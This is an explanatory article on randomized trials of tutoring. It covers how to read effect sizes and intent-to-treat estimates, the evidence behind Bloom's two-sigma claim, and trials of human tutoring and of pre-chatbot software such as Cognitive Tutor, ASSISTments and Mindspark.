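# What randomized trials show about AI tutoring and how it fails

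## How a trial of a tutor works and what its numbers mean

An AI tutor is a computer program that teaches one student at a time by setting problems, responding to answers and offering help. A parent or school considering one wants to know whether a student will know more after using it, when the tutor is gone. Good marks on the exercises don't show this, because a student can do well with help but learn little. The most reliable evidence comes from randomized trials, in which researchers choose at random which students get the tutor. They can then attribute later differences between the groups to the tutor, within a known margin of error.

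The trials cover three kinds of tutoring:

- Human tutors work with one student or a few at a time. A good one spots the particular error, explains the missed step and picks the next problem to suit. Intensive programs often cost several thousand dollars per student a year, according to Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, a trial of an AI tutor in Tennessee middle schools.
- Practice software, also called computer-assisted learning, sets exercises and gives feedback that its makers wrote in advance. The more elaborate kind, the intelligent tutoring system, tracks which skills a student has mastered and chooses hints and problems accordingly. It can mark an answer wrong and show a stored hint, but it can't discuss the mistake.
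- Chatbot tutors run on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and write their replies as the conversation goes. They can take up a question in the student's own words. They can also simply do the exercise, so some developers add guardrails: instructions or limits that make the chatbot give hints and questions instead of answers.

### Why chance has to decide

A trial can assign students to groups at random, one by one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned each of 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College to one of two computer labs, then drew lots to decide which lab could use AI. Students' motivation and prior knowledge did not affect the draw, so the two groups differ in these traits, and even in traits nobody measured, only by chance. Statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance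 is likely to produce.

Schools can rarely randomize individual students, because a teacher can't easily run two different lessons in one room, and students who have the tutor may show it to those who don't. Researchers therefore often use cluster randomization, assigning whole classes, grades or instructors. In each of 18 schools, Oreopoulos and Low randomly chose one or two of three grades to use Khanmigo, a chatbot tutor from the non-profit Khan Academy, in their remedial math sessions. This gave them thousands of test scores but only 53 groups, so chance was more likely to create an imbalance than if they had assigned thousands of students individually. The tutor was assigned more often to the higher grades, which had more remedial students in the first year, though starting math scores were nearly equal. The margin of error has to reflect the number of groups, so class-level trials need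 many classes.

Comparing students who used a program a lot with students who used it a little is no substitute for a lottery, because more motivated students might both practice more and improve more. Khan Academy's *Elevating Math Scores* (2023) made this comparison for 329,957 students who had access to its practice software. The 18,009 students, about 5 percent, who practiced at least the recommended 30 minutes a week beat their expected growth by 26 to 38 percent. Khan Academy conceded that motivation might contribute to both the practice and the improvement.

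There is direct evidence that heavy users differ from other students to begin with. Grimaldi, Weatherholtz and Millwood Hill, three researchers at Khan Academy, looked at reading scores as well as math scores in *Estimating the causal effects of Khan Academy MAP Accelerator across demographic subgroups*. A math program should do little for reading, yet reading growth also rose with time spent on the program. The researchers then subtracted the reading pattern from the math pattern and estimated a benefit of 0.26 standard deviations for the recommended dose (a standard deviation, or SD, is the usual spread of scores among students). The subtraction removes the effect of anything that raises both subjects equally, but not the effect of a liking for math. Laurence Holt, in Education Next's *The 5 Percent Problem* (2024), objected that the few students who reach the recommended dose might have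 done just as well with pencil and paper.

More careful methods reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Eames and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-assisted learning in the real world*, followed over 200,000 students for three years and compared the same teacher's classes across years when they practiced more or less. To exclude the effect of a student's own motivation, they used only the practice minutes of the student's classmates, as co-author Bogdan Yamkovenko explains in *Isolating the Impact of EdTech in Real-World Classrooms*. They estimated a gain of 0.031 SD for 6.6 hours of practice a year, and projected 0.085 SD at 30 minutes a week. The drop from Grimaldi and colleagues' 0.26 overstates the correction, because that figure is in SDs of growth rather than SDs of scores. A teacher who started using the software in the same year as some other improvement could still distort the result.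 Co-author Emma Brunskill acknowledges in Stanford University's *Even small amounts of online math practice can improve skills* (2026) that without random assignment, other causes remain possible.

### The size of an effect

Tests use different scales, so researchers convert their results into SDs:

effect in SD = (average score with the tutor − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

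On a test with an SD of 100 points, a 25-point advantage is an effect of 0.25 SD. If scores follow the usual bell curve, an effect also translates into a change in percentile rank, a student's place among 100 students ordered from lowest score to highest. An effect of 0.25 SD moves a student from the middle, the 50th percentile, to about the 60th. The same effect moves a weak student up fewer places, because fewer students have scores close to theirs.

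| Effect | A student at the 50th percentile moves to about | A student at the 10th percentile moves to about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 SD | 52nd | 11th |
| 0.10 SD | 54th | 12th |
| 0.20 SD | 58th | 14th |
| 0.25 SD | 60th | 15th |
| 0.30 SD | 62nd | 16th |

Whether 0.10 SD is a large effect depends on what other programs achieve. In the 1960s the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed calling 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, and many people still use those labels. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, pointed out that Cohen based them on a handful of small laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft collected 1,942 effects on standardized tests from 747 randomized education trials and found a median of 0.10 SD. On this basis Kraft suggested calling effects under 0.05 small and effects of 0.20 or more large. By fifth grade, students improve by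 about 0.40 SD or less over an entire school year, so an effect of 0.20 is roughly half a year's progress or more. Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36 percent of trial effects were below 0.05 SD, and counting unpublished failures would raise that share.

Two effects of 0.20 SD aren't necessarily equal. Kraft noted that tests researchers write to match the lesson often produce effects two to four times as large as broad standardized tests do. The size of an effect also depends on which SD is used. In one trial of human tutoring in Chicago, the effect was 0.23 SD measured against the spread among the comparison students and 0.19 SD against the wider national spread. Converting effects into "months of learning" is even worse, because young children learn much faster than teenagers. By Kraft's figures, 0.20 SD in math is less than two months of progress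 for a second grader and more than seven for a ninth grader.

Every estimate also has a margin of error. Oreopoulos and Low found that the Tennessee program raised scores by 1.26 percentile ranks per term, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of 0.60. The customary margin of about two standard errors either way gives a range of roughly 0.1 to 2.4 ranks. The program probably helped, but the gain may have been too small to notice.

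### Being offered a tutor and using it

Some students who get a tutor never open it. Take-up is the share of assigned students who use the tutor at all, and dosage is how much a student uses it, in minutes, sessions or problems. About 70 percent of the Middlebury students who were allowed AI used it. Take-up can be high even when dosage is low. Oreopoulos and Low found in the second year's message records that 96 percent of students had written to Khanmigo at least once, but the median student wrote to it on only a third of the days they practiced.

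The intent-to-treat effect is the average effect of being assigned the tutor, whether or not the student used it. Researchers calculate it by comparing everyone assigned to the tutor with everyone who wasn't. A school deciding whether to hand out a tutor should look at this effect first, since some of its own students will also ignore the tutor. The effect on users is the effect on students who used the tutor because they were assigned it. Researchers calculate it from the intent-to-treat effect rather than by comparing users with everyone else, because users may have been more motivated to begin with.

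In an invented example, a district offers a tutor to 1,000 students chosen by lot, and another 1,000 carry on as before. Half of the assigned students use the tutor. At the end of the year, the assigned group is 0.10 SD ahead on average. If the 500 who ignored the tutor gained nothing from the offer, the whole advantage must come from the 500 who used it, and their average gain is 0.10 ÷ 0.5 = 0.20 SD. EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, gives the general rule, which is to divide the intent-to-treat effect by the share of students who used the tutor because they were assigned to it.

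The rule works only if assignment changes nothing except use of the tutor. Suppose that teachers in the assigned classes also spent more time on math, and that this raised everyone's scores in those classes by 0.04 SD. Then only 0.06 of the 0.10 SD comes from the tutor, and the effect on users is 0.12 SD instead of 0.20. The result also applies only to students who used the tutor. Those who did not use it might have gained less or more from it.

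In real trials the gap between the two figures can be wide. *Not Too Late* (Guryan, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) tested human math tutoring in Chicago secondary schools. A summary from the Overdeck Family Foundation gives 0.12 SD for students offered the tutoring and 0.28 SD for those who attended at least one session. Both figures are correct, and people who run a program tend to prefer the larger. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan wanted readers of the Tennessee trial to focus on 0.14 SD, the estimate for students who took part for the full second year. He thought the intent-to-treat effects of 0.06 to 0.08 SD understated the result. Students counted as taking part if they were enrolled in the remedial sessions, whether or not they talked to the chatbot.

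Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, also described the 0.14 as the result of isolating the students who stayed in the program all year. Oreopoulos and Low actually calculated it by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share of students still taking part. Students left the sessions when their scores became good enough, so keeping only those who stayed would have excluded the students the program had helped most. When Oreopoulos and Low tried that restriction as a check, the remaining Khanmigo students had started 0.09 SD behind the remaining comparison students, about twice the gap in the full sample. Their own estimate of 0.14 is too high if students who left kept some of the benefit.

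Other studies exclude students who use the program too little. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* describes a non-randomized study that began with 2,187 pupils and ended with 810, after its researchers removed those with too much missing data or too little participation. Results from such a sample apply to diligent pupils.

### Which test, and compared with what

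A score a student earns with AI measures what the student and the AI can do together. In the Middlebury experiment, students first wrote an essay, and those in the AI group could let ChatGPT draft it. The share of text that a detector flagged as machine-written was 22 percentage points higher in that group, so a better grade on the essay could reflect better understanding or just the chatbot's prose. To separate the two, Contractor and Reyes gave everyone an unassisted test (one taken without AI) right after the essay. About a week later, they gave a delayed test, also unassisted, and had the students write a second essay on the same topic with no outside help. The delayed test comes closest to answering the parent's question. It's also harder to do well on, since measured gains often shrink after the teaching ends, which researchers call fade-out.

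A trial measures a tutor's effect against a comparison condition, which is what the students without the tutor do instead. In the Tennessee trial, the comparison students had remedial sessions of the same length, and in 14 of the 18 schools those sessions included other practice software. The result therefore measures how much better Khan Academy with Khanmigo did than the district's usual mix, which is a tougher standard than no help. It doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect, because the Khanmigo students also got different exercises, matched to their test scores.

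Trials of AI tutors differ widely in what they compare the tutor with. Contractor and Reyes list studies that compare the AI with active classroom teaching, human tutors, note-taking, and a version of the same tutor that gave every student the problems in a fixed order. A small effect in the last case would mean only that adjusting the order adds little, and the tutor itself could still be excellent. *How In-School Supervised Ed-Tech Support Produces Massive Learning Gains* reports a trial in 83 Indian government schools, all of which had Khan Academy. The schools that got supervised support in using it were chosen at random, so the trial measured the effect of adding supervision to the software.

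If students use the tutor on top of normal lessons, some of the gain may come from extra study time, which a worksheet would also have provided. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same 35-minute limit, and Oreopoulos and Low placed the tutor inside sessions that students already attended.

A team with several tests, several school terms and many subgroups can usually find a good result somewhere. Preregistration limits this by having researchers publicly record, ideally before they see any results, which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyze them. Kraft found a median effect of 0.03 SD in trials funded by the US Department of Education, which requires preregistration and reporting, compared with 0.10 SD overall. Some of that gap may have other causes, such as trial size, since large trials of every kind tend to show smaller effects.

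Registration also lets outsiders check whether researchers departed from their plan or left out results. The Middlebury and Tennessee teams both registered their trials. Oreopoulos and Low had planned to exclude one school with staffing problems from the second year only, but they excluded it from both years and disclosed the change. They had also registered Tennessee's annual state math test as a second main outcome, but as of August 2026 they had not reported its results.

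## Human tutoring as the benchmark

Much of the hope for AI tutors goes back to Benjamin Bloom's 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem." Bloom, an educational psychologist, argued that human tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations (two sigma), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 98th. The problem was that no school system could afford a tutor for every student, so he asked researchers to find a cheaper method that worked nearly as well.

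*Two-Sigma Tutoring*, a 2024 Education Next article by public affairs professor Paul von Hippel, describes how software developers took up the challenge. In 2001, a developer of intelligent tutoring systems claimed that these systems were solving Bloom's problem. In 2023, Sal Khan promoted the launch of Khanmigo with a talk titled "The Two Sigma Solution".

### Where the two standard deviations came from

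Bloom's figure rested on the dissertations of two PhD students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Von Hippel read both and found small, well-designed experiments that lasted three weeks. Fourth and fifth graders learned probability and eighth graders learned cartography, topics that were new to them. The experiments randomly assigned students to ordinary whole-class teaching, a tutor, or "mastery learning", in which a class is taught together but students who do badly on a quiz get corrections and take another. On the final test, the tutored students did score about 2 SD higher than the whole-class group.

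But the tutored students received more than tutoring. Those who scored below 80 percent on a unit quiz (90 percent in Burke's experiment) also reviewed what they had missed and took a new quiz, while the whole-class students took one quiz and moved on. In the third week of Anania's experiment, tutored students scored 30 percentage points higher on the second quiz than on the first. Burke estimated that the corrections and retests gave tutored students about an extra hour of instruction a week. The mastery-learning group had the same retesting without a tutor and finished about 1.1 SD ahead of the whole-class group. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the tutored group's lead for the tutoring itself, including any effect of the tutors' special training.

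Even 0.9 SD is far more than tutoring usually achieves on a school's own tests, probably mainly because the test covered only three weeks of material, all of it new to the students. A 1982 meta-analysis by Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled the results of 65 tutoring studies and found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 SD on standardized tests. Anania's and Burke's tutors did about as well as tutors normally do on narrow tests. They also replaced the classroom teacher entirely, whereas most tutors supplement one.

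Only one of those 65 studies, a dissertation with 32 tutored students, found an effect of 2 SD. The review that Bloom cited as the source for a table of effects reported an effect of 0.40 SD for tutoring. Bloom kept that number but relabeled it as the effect of remedial tutoring by other students, and put 2.00 for tutoring at the top of the table.

### What tutoring achieves on average

The most cited modern estimate of tutoring's average effect is 0.288 SD, from *The Promise of Tutoring for PreK–12 Learning* (Nickow, Oreopoulos and Quan, 2024), which pooled 89 randomized trials. The effects were similar for reading (0.290) and math (0.268). An earlier version, *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), reported 0.37 SD from 96 trials. According to a summary by EdCentral, the published version excluded tests written by the researchers or program developers. That probably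 explains some of the drop.

The 2020 version includes only trials in which a person taught one student or a small group, from preschool to the end of secondary school, on top of normal classes. The comparison students had to have no tutor, and the tutoring could not be combined with software or other remedial help. These rules excluded Anania and Burke, because their tutors replaced the class. The main analysis used only tests given within three months after the tutoring ended, so the average provides little evidence about whether the gains faded later.

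EdCentral gives these effects for different kinds of program in the published version:

| Feature | Effect in SD |
|---|---|
| Tutor | teacher 0.39, paraprofessional 0.30, volunteer or parent 0.17 |
| Grade | kindergarten 0.41, first grade 0.38, lower after that |
| Time of day | during school 0.31, after school 0.21 |
| Group size | one student 0.32, small group 0.26 |

A paraprofessional is a tutor employed by the program who isn't a certified teacher. Nobody randomized these features across trials, so the table can't show that switching from volunteers to teachers would double a program's effect. In the 2020 version, teachers' advantage over paraprofessionals came mainly from first grade, where it was largely due to Reading Recovery, a program whose tutors are certified teachers with an additional year-long graduate course. Paid tutors don't guarantee a gain either. Huffaker, Lee and colleagues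 (2025), in *Beyond the One-Teacher Model*, ran two randomized trials of paraprofessionals tutoring young children in math and reading and found no overall effect in either.

These averages apply more to young children learning to read than to the students in most AI trials. Nearly 80 percent of the studies in the 2020 version involved reading, almost half included first graders, and only 7 percent of the programs served sixth grade or above. The decline in effects with age came entirely from reading programs, while math effects, if anything, rose up to fifth grade.

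### Daily tutoring in high schools

The best evidence on older students comes from the two Chicago trials by Guryan and colleagues, which covered 5,343 students entering ninth or tenth grade. Saga Education gave pairs of students 50 minutes of math tutoring every school day, in addition to their regular math class. Tutors spent about half of each session on gaps from earlier grades and half on current classwork. Most were recent college graduates who had about 100 hours of training and earned $17,000 a year plus benefits.

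The effect on students who used the tutoring was 0.18 SD in the first trial and 0.40 SD in the second. The comparison condition may explain some of the difference. In the first trial, tutoring mostly replaced a second daily algebra class, so many comparison students were getting extra math too, while in the second it usually replaced an elective such as art. Students who used the tutoring were still 0.23 SD ahead in eleventh grade, a year or two after it ended.

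Guryan and colleagues found some support, though only suggestive, for the idea that the tutoring worked because tutors could match the teaching to each student's level. Surveys showed no sign that tutored students had closer relationships with adults, or more grit, than the comparison students. For developers of AI tutors, matching would be a more encouraging explanation than an adult's interest in the student, which software would struggle to copy.

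Saga then tried to serve more students with each tutor. In *Can Technology Facilitate Scale?* (2024), Monica Bhatt, Guryan and colleagues tested a version in Chicago and New York City in which each tutor had four ninth graders. The tutor taught two while the other two practiced on software in the same room, and the pairs swapped the next day. My Backyard News reports that this version cost nearly a third less and needed half as many tutors, with no loss of effectiveness. Oreopoulos and Low write more cautiously that such hybrids "show promise" of keeping most of the effect. Students using the software still had a tutor in the room, so the trial did not test software on its own.

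### Why effects shrink as programs grow

After the pandemic, 46 percent of US public schools took up intensive tutoring, according to a federal survey that The Hechinger Report cites. Most of the trials that had inspired them were tiny. Kraft, Schueler and Falken (2024), in *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale*, pooled 265 randomized trials and found an average effect of 0.42 SD, but 59 percent of the studies tested programs with fewer than 100 students. The average fell steadily with size:

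| Students offered tutoring | Average effect in SD |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 | 0.55 |
| 100 to 399 | 0.32 |
| 400 to 999 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.14 |

With only US programs and standardized tests included, the last two figures become 0.21 and 0.16 SD. The figure for the largest programs is uncertain because only nine trials in the whole collection were that big. It also matters most for policy, because about three-quarters of US public school students, by the researchers' estimate, live in districts where a typical tutoring program would have to serve at least 1,000 students.

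Broader tests explain only a little of this. Excluding researcher-written tests lowered the overall average by 0.07 SD. Larger programs also planned less tutoring, with an average of 27 hours in programs with more than 1,000 students and 39 hours in those with 100 to 399. They were less likely to offer one-to-one tutoring, and sharing a tutor can sharply reduce individual teaching. In a study of online reading tutors that Chalkbeat (2025) describes, teaching aimed at one child made up 65 percent of what tutors said in one-to-one sessions but only 21 percent when there were two children. Differences in program design and study methods accounted for roughly 30 percent of the link between program size and effect.

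Some of the rest may be statistical. A small program often picks students with very similar scores, and dividing by their small standard deviation makes the effect look bigger. Unpublished failures could also inflate the averages for small trials, though the evidence on this is mixed. And a growing program may reach students who have less to gain.

The hours above are what programs planned, and students often got fewer. Kraft and colleagues describe nonrandomized research by Carbonari and colleagues on four districts that struggled with staffing and attendance in 2021–22. The effects on math were all below 0.04 SD. Even with good delivery, gains can be small. Nashville largely solved both problems by hiring its own teachers to tutor more than 4,000 students, but scores rose by only 0.09 SD in reading and not at all in math.

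Larger programs had smaller effects, but the drop was less steep among programs that followed the recommended design. That design is in-person tutoring during the school day, at least three times a week and for at least 15 hours in total, with no more than three students per tutor and a set curriculum. Among these programs, those with 100 to 399 students had an effect 18 percent lower than the smallest ones, compared with 42 percent lower across all programs.

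### When families have to opt in

Online tutoring widens the supply of tutors, but students at home have to log on. *Virtual Tutoring with Computer-Assisted Learning* (Oreopoulos, Dong and Low, 2026) tested how many students would. Teachers in Toronto nominated students in grades 4 to 8 who were falling behind on their Khan Academy exercises. A lottery then decided which families were offered free weekly tutoring over Zoom with a university student volunteer, who would stay on the call while the child did the exercises. Both groups kept using Khan Academy in class.

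In the first year, only 45 percent of the students whose families received the offer attended a session. Parents had to answer a general invitation, create an account on an outside platform and book the sessions themselves. In the second year, the teacher's message asked only when the child was free, and staff set up a standing weekly appointment. Take-up rose to 83 percent. The researchers didn't randomize this change, and other things differed between the years, but about two-thirds of the rise came from more families answering the invitation.

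Dosage remained low in the second year, when students who had started tutoring had a session in only about two-fifths of the weeks. Most hadn't quit, since students who missed a week were almost as likely to have a session the next week as students who hadn't. Being offered tutoring added about six hours of Khan Academy practice per student over the year. The intent-to-treat effect on a math test was 0.055 SD, with a margin of error from −0.09 to 0.20, which is too imprecise to distinguish a small gain from none.

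A similar Italian program with volunteer tutors raised math scores by about 0.2 SD, but families had agreed to take part before the lottery, so the trial excluded those who would have ignored the offer. An AI tutor that students use at home faces the same problem of ignored offers as the Toronto program, and it has no volunteer waiting for the student on a call.

### What tutoring costs, and a fair benchmark

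Saga's program cost $3,200 to $4,800 per student per year at the time of the Chicago trials. The version with four students per tutor costs about $2,600, according to Social Programs That Work (2024), a site that reviews evaluations of social programs. Cheap tutoring can be poor value. Von Hippel describes four districts that paid private companies $1,100 to $2,000 per student between 2008 and 2012 and got about half an hour of tutoring a week. Only Chicago saw a benefit, which averaged 0.06 SD.

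Von Hippel suggests that AI tutors aim for a third of a standard deviation (SD), the typical effect of an intense, well-designed human program on a broad test. That is a sensible goal, but a hard one for software that a district gives to thousands of students, because human tutoring rarely reaches it at that scale. For a large US program, a fairer benchmark is the 0.16 to 0.21 SD that Kraft and colleagues found. That range is roughly a tenth of Bloom's figure, because Bloom's came from a brief experiment that combined full-time tutoring with retesting and measured the result on a narrow test.

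The benchmark has to match the way a trial measures its effect. Kraft and colleagues used intent-to-treat effects wherever they could, so an AI tutor's effect on users should be compared with Saga's 0.28 SD effect on users rather than with their estimate. If researchers wrote a narrow test to fit the lessons, the human benchmark is closer to the 0.84 SD in the 1982 meta-analysis, and an AI tutor with an effect of 0.4 SD on such a test hasn't matched human tutoring. Trials that compare AI and human tutors directly avoid these adjustments.

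Neither modern meta-analysis covers university students, and few trials have tested human tutoring at universities. In *What's Old Is New*, Duchi, Hartog and Sun (2026) randomized students in a Stanford probability course to weekly tutorials, where groups of four took turns solving problems they hadn't seen before at the board. Among the 64 students who took the final exam and agreed to share their data, the tutorial group scored about 11 percentage points higher. Tutorials counted toward the grade, but the comparison students could skip their own weekly sections, so extra study time may explain part of the gain.

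A cheaper program can count as a success with a smaller effect. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that the Tennessee Khanmigo program costs roughly $15 per student per year, less than a hundredth of the cost of Saga's cheaper version. Khanmigo's intent-to-treat effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD is less than half of what large human tutoring programs achieve, but a district could buy the program for every student who needs help.

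## Tutoring software before chatbots

Schools had cheap software tutors long before chatbots. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University tested intelligent tutoring systems in Pittsburgh classrooms in the 1980s, and randomized trials of several later programs have taken place in dozens of ordinary schools. Those trials show how much a tutor can achieve without conversation, and they provide the baseline that a chatbot needs to exceed.

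### How an intelligent tutoring system works

Suppose a student has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. The program does three things:

1. It checks each step. The program contains rules for correct moves and for common mistakes. If the student writes 3x = 15, this matches the rule "subtract 5 from both sides" and the program accepts it. If the student writes 3x = 25, this matches a rule for adding 5 instead of subtracting it, and the program shows a message that its developers wrote for that mistake. A student who asks for help usually gets a general reminder first, then more specific hints, and finally the step itself.
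2. It updates its estimate of which skills the student has mastered.
3. It picks the next problem. It looks for one that needs skills the student hasn't mastered yet, and starts a new topic once the estimates for the current one are high enough.

Simpler practice software checks only the final answer. It can mark x = 8.33 wrong, but it can't find the step where the student made the mistake.

Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program from the company Carnegie Learning, estimates mastery with a method called knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in 1995. For each skill, the program stores the probability that the student has learned it, and revises that probability after every attempt. Say it starts at 0.40. The program also needs three other figures, which developers estimate from the answers of earlier students. In this invented example:

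- a student who has the skill still slips 10 percent of the time
- a student who lacks the skill guesses the right step 20 percent of the time
- a student who lacks the skill has a 20 percent chance of learning it from each attempt.

The student gets the step right. The probability of having the skill and getting the step right is 0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36, and the probability of lacking it and guessing right is 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12. Therefore:

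probability of mastery = 0.36 ÷ (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The student may also have learned the skill from this attempt, so the program adds 20 percent of the remaining 0.25, which gives 0.80. A second correct step raises the estimate to 0.96, above the usual threshold of 0.95, so the program treats the skill as mastered. A mistake on the second attempt would instead lower the estimate from 0.80 to 0.47. The estimate would stay above zero because students who have the skill sometimes slip.

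The estimate depends on the accuracy of the figures behind it. If students who lack the skill actually guess right 40 percent of the time, two correct steps justify a probability of only 0.86, and the program moves the student on too early. Some programs use a simpler rule. ASSISTments, a free homework platform, has practice sets that students finish by answering three questions in a row correctly, according to ASSISTments' *Year Long Study on Homework*.

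### Why reviews and school trials disagree

In reviews that pool many studies, these systems look almost as good as human tutors. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review, *The Relative Effectiveness of Human Tutoring, Intelligent Tutoring Systems, and Other Tutoring Systems*, compared each kind of tutoring with no tutoring. On average, human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, software that checks each step by 0.76, and software that checks only the final answer by 0.31.

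Ma, Adesope, Nesbit and Liu (2014), in *Intelligent Tutoring Systems and Learning Outcomes*, found smaller effects of 0.42 SD compared with a teacher teaching a large class and 0.35 SD compared with a textbook or workbook. They found no reliable difference between the software and human tutors. *A systematic review of AI-driven intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) in K-12 education* (2025) covers 28 school studies with 4,597 students. The effects were mostly positive, but weaker when the comparison students used simpler tutoring software.

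*Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Kulik and Fletcher, 2016) found a median effect of 0.66 SD in 50 controlled evaluations. As with human tutoring, the effect depended heavily on the test. It averaged 0.73 SD on tests that researchers or developers had written locally, but only 0.13 SD on standardized tests.

Kulik and Fletcher attribute this gap to how closely the test matched the lessons. In another invented example, a tutor that teaches linear equations raises the share of linear-equation questions students get right by 20 percentage points and has no other effect.

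| | Developer's test | Standardized test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 20 | 40 |
| Questions on linear equations | 20 | 5 |
| Extra correct answers | 4 | 1 |
| Standard deviation, in questions | 5 | 8 |
| Effect | 0.80 SD | 0.13 SD |

The students learned the same amount in both columns. A developer's test may also use the program's wording and layout, or cover topics that the comparison students' teachers skipped. A standardized test is a better measure of whether students have improved at math in general, though it can miss real learning if the questions are too hard for them.

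Large school trials rarely use developers' tests, and their results are closer to those in the right-hand column. Oreopoulos and Low put the usual effect of math practice software in randomized trials at 0.05 to 0.20 standard deviations.

### Cognitive Tutor in algebra classes

John Pane and colleagues ran one of the largest of these trials for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and published it in 2014. They matched almost 150 middle and high schools in seven US states into pairs and randomly chose one school in each pair to use Cognitive Tutor. Each school took part for two years, with a new group of students in the second year. The researchers deliberately gave schools no more help than Carnegie Learning, the software's maker, gave its ordinary customers.

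Schools using Cognitive Tutor got a whole algebra course with its own textbook. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US government's service for rating education research, describes the course in its review of *Effectiveness of Cognitive Tutor Algebra I at Scale* (2026). Students were supposed to spend three days a week in teacher-led lessons and two on the software, and teachers had four days of training. Comparison schools kept their existing algebra courses.

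In the first year, the program had no detectable effect. In *The Effect of an Intelligent Tutor on Performance on Specific Posttest Problems*, Sales, Prihar and colleagues describe the estimates as close to zero in middle schools and slightly negative in high schools. In the second year, students in Cognitive Tutor schools scored about 0.20 SD higher at both levels, but only the high school result was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce it. Even that result is borderline, and the What Works Clearinghouse lists it as not significant.

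The software's records don't show students using it more or following its plan more closely in the second year, so they don't support the obvious explanation for the improvement, that teachers needed a year to learn how to use the software properly. *Mastery Learning in Practice* (Israni, Sales and Pane, 2018) studied the records of 4,460 students in 18 of the high schools. Median use fell from 33 hours in the first year to 24 in the second. The share of sections (short groups of problems on related skills) that ended with the student mastering the material also fell, from 85 to 81 percent.

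In most of the other sections, the student ran out of problems without mastering the skills, and the software moved them on anyway. *The Role of Mastery Learning in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2017) uses the term "wheel-spinning" for students who get stuck like this. Teachers could also move students to another section. In Texas, they did this in 3 percent of sections in the first year and 14 percent in the second, and the share of sections mastered fell from 84 to 59 percent. Many schools also ordered customized versions that changed the sequence of topics, often to fit state standards or exams.

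Perhaps teachers had become better at the three days of ordinary lessons, or were using the software for the topics that mattered most. The trial can't show which explanation is right, because schools got the lessons and the software together. Ignoring the mastery rule probably wasn't what helped. In a non-randomized analysis, Israni and colleagues found that students whose teachers moved them on early tended to score lower on the final test, though this varied widely between classrooms.

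### ASSISTments in Maine and North Carolina

ASSISTments changes much less about a school's teaching. Students do their usual textbook homework online, find out immediately whether each answer is right, and can ask for hints. The next morning, the teacher has a report showing which problems the class got wrong and which students are struggling.

In *Online Mathematics Homework Increases Student Achievement*, Roschelle, Feng and colleagues (2016) tested ASSISTments with seventh graders in Maine, where the state gave every student a laptop. They randomly assigned 45 schools either to use ASSISTments, with training for the teachers, or to continue as before. After two years, students in the ASSISTments schools scored 0.18 SD higher on a standardized test, with a margin of error of ±0.12 SD. Students who had started with low math scores benefited most.

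Sales and colleagues estimated the effect of ASSISTments on each multiple-choice question in the Maine test. The effects differed between questions, but they weren't larger on questions closer to what students had practiced, as would be expected if the tutor taught specific skills. Students may have learned something more general from doing their homework with feedback, or teachers may have used the reports to improve lessons on other topics too. The researchers may also have missed a real link, because they relied on one staff member's judgment of which skills each question tested.

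The pandemic disrupted a second trial, in 63 North Carolina schools. Schools closed during the main study year, 2019–20, and 43 percent of the teachers assigned to ASSISTments kept using it remotely, according to the Overdeck Family Foundation. The state canceled the test that would have measured the immediate effect, so the researchers used the next year's state test, which students took as they were finishing eighth grade, a year after the program had ended.

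Students from the ASSISTments schools were still ahead. Social Programs That Work estimates their advantage at 31 percent of a typical eighth grader's yearly progress, and the Maine effect at 60 percent of a typical seventh grader's. If a year's progress is about the same size in both grades, the North Carolina effect is about half the Maine effect, or roughly 0.1 SD. In its review of *Technology-Based Support Shows Promising Long-Term Impact on Math Learning* (2025), What Works Clearinghouse gives the trial its highest rating for research design and counts 5,991 students in the analysis.

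This is unusually good evidence that a gain from practice software can last. How much of the original gain survived is unknown because nobody measured it at the end of seventh grade.

### Mindspark in Delhi and Rajasthan

The software trial with the most striking results tested Mindspark, a program from the company Educational Initiatives, in India. Mindspark begins with a diagnostic test and then adjusts its problems after every activity. A seventh grader working at a fourth-grade level gets fourth-grade problems, whatever the class textbook covers. The program also uses patterns in earlier students' errors to infer the probable misunderstanding behind a wrong answer.

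In *Disrupting Education?* (2019), Muralidharan, Singh and Ganimian tested the tutoring software Mindspark at after-school centers in Delhi. A lottery offered free places to about half of 619 students, nearly all in grades 6 to 9. After four and a half months, the lottery winners scored 0.37 SD higher in math and 0.23 SD higher in Hindi than the other students, though they attended only 58 percent of the sessions on average. The researchers wrote the tests independently of the company and included questions across a wide range of difficulty.

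Part of the explanation is that these students were learning little at school. According to the 2017 version of *Disrupting Education?*, the average sixth grader was about 2.5 grade levels behind in math, and the average ninth grader about 4.5. Students in the same grade spanned five or six grade levels, but teachers taught them all from the textbook for their grade. The weakest third of comparison students made no measurable progress during the study. Mindspark raised the scores of weak and strong students by similar amounts, so the weakest made progress when they would otherwise have learned almost nothing.

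The lottery winners also got a lot of extra teaching at the centers, with six 90-minute sessions a week, half on the software and half in a group with a teaching assistant. The trial can't separate the effect of the software from that of the extra time or the assistant. Another trial in Delhi tested after-school group tutoring without software and found no effect on test scores. That makes it more likely that the software mattered, though the two programs may have differed in other ways.

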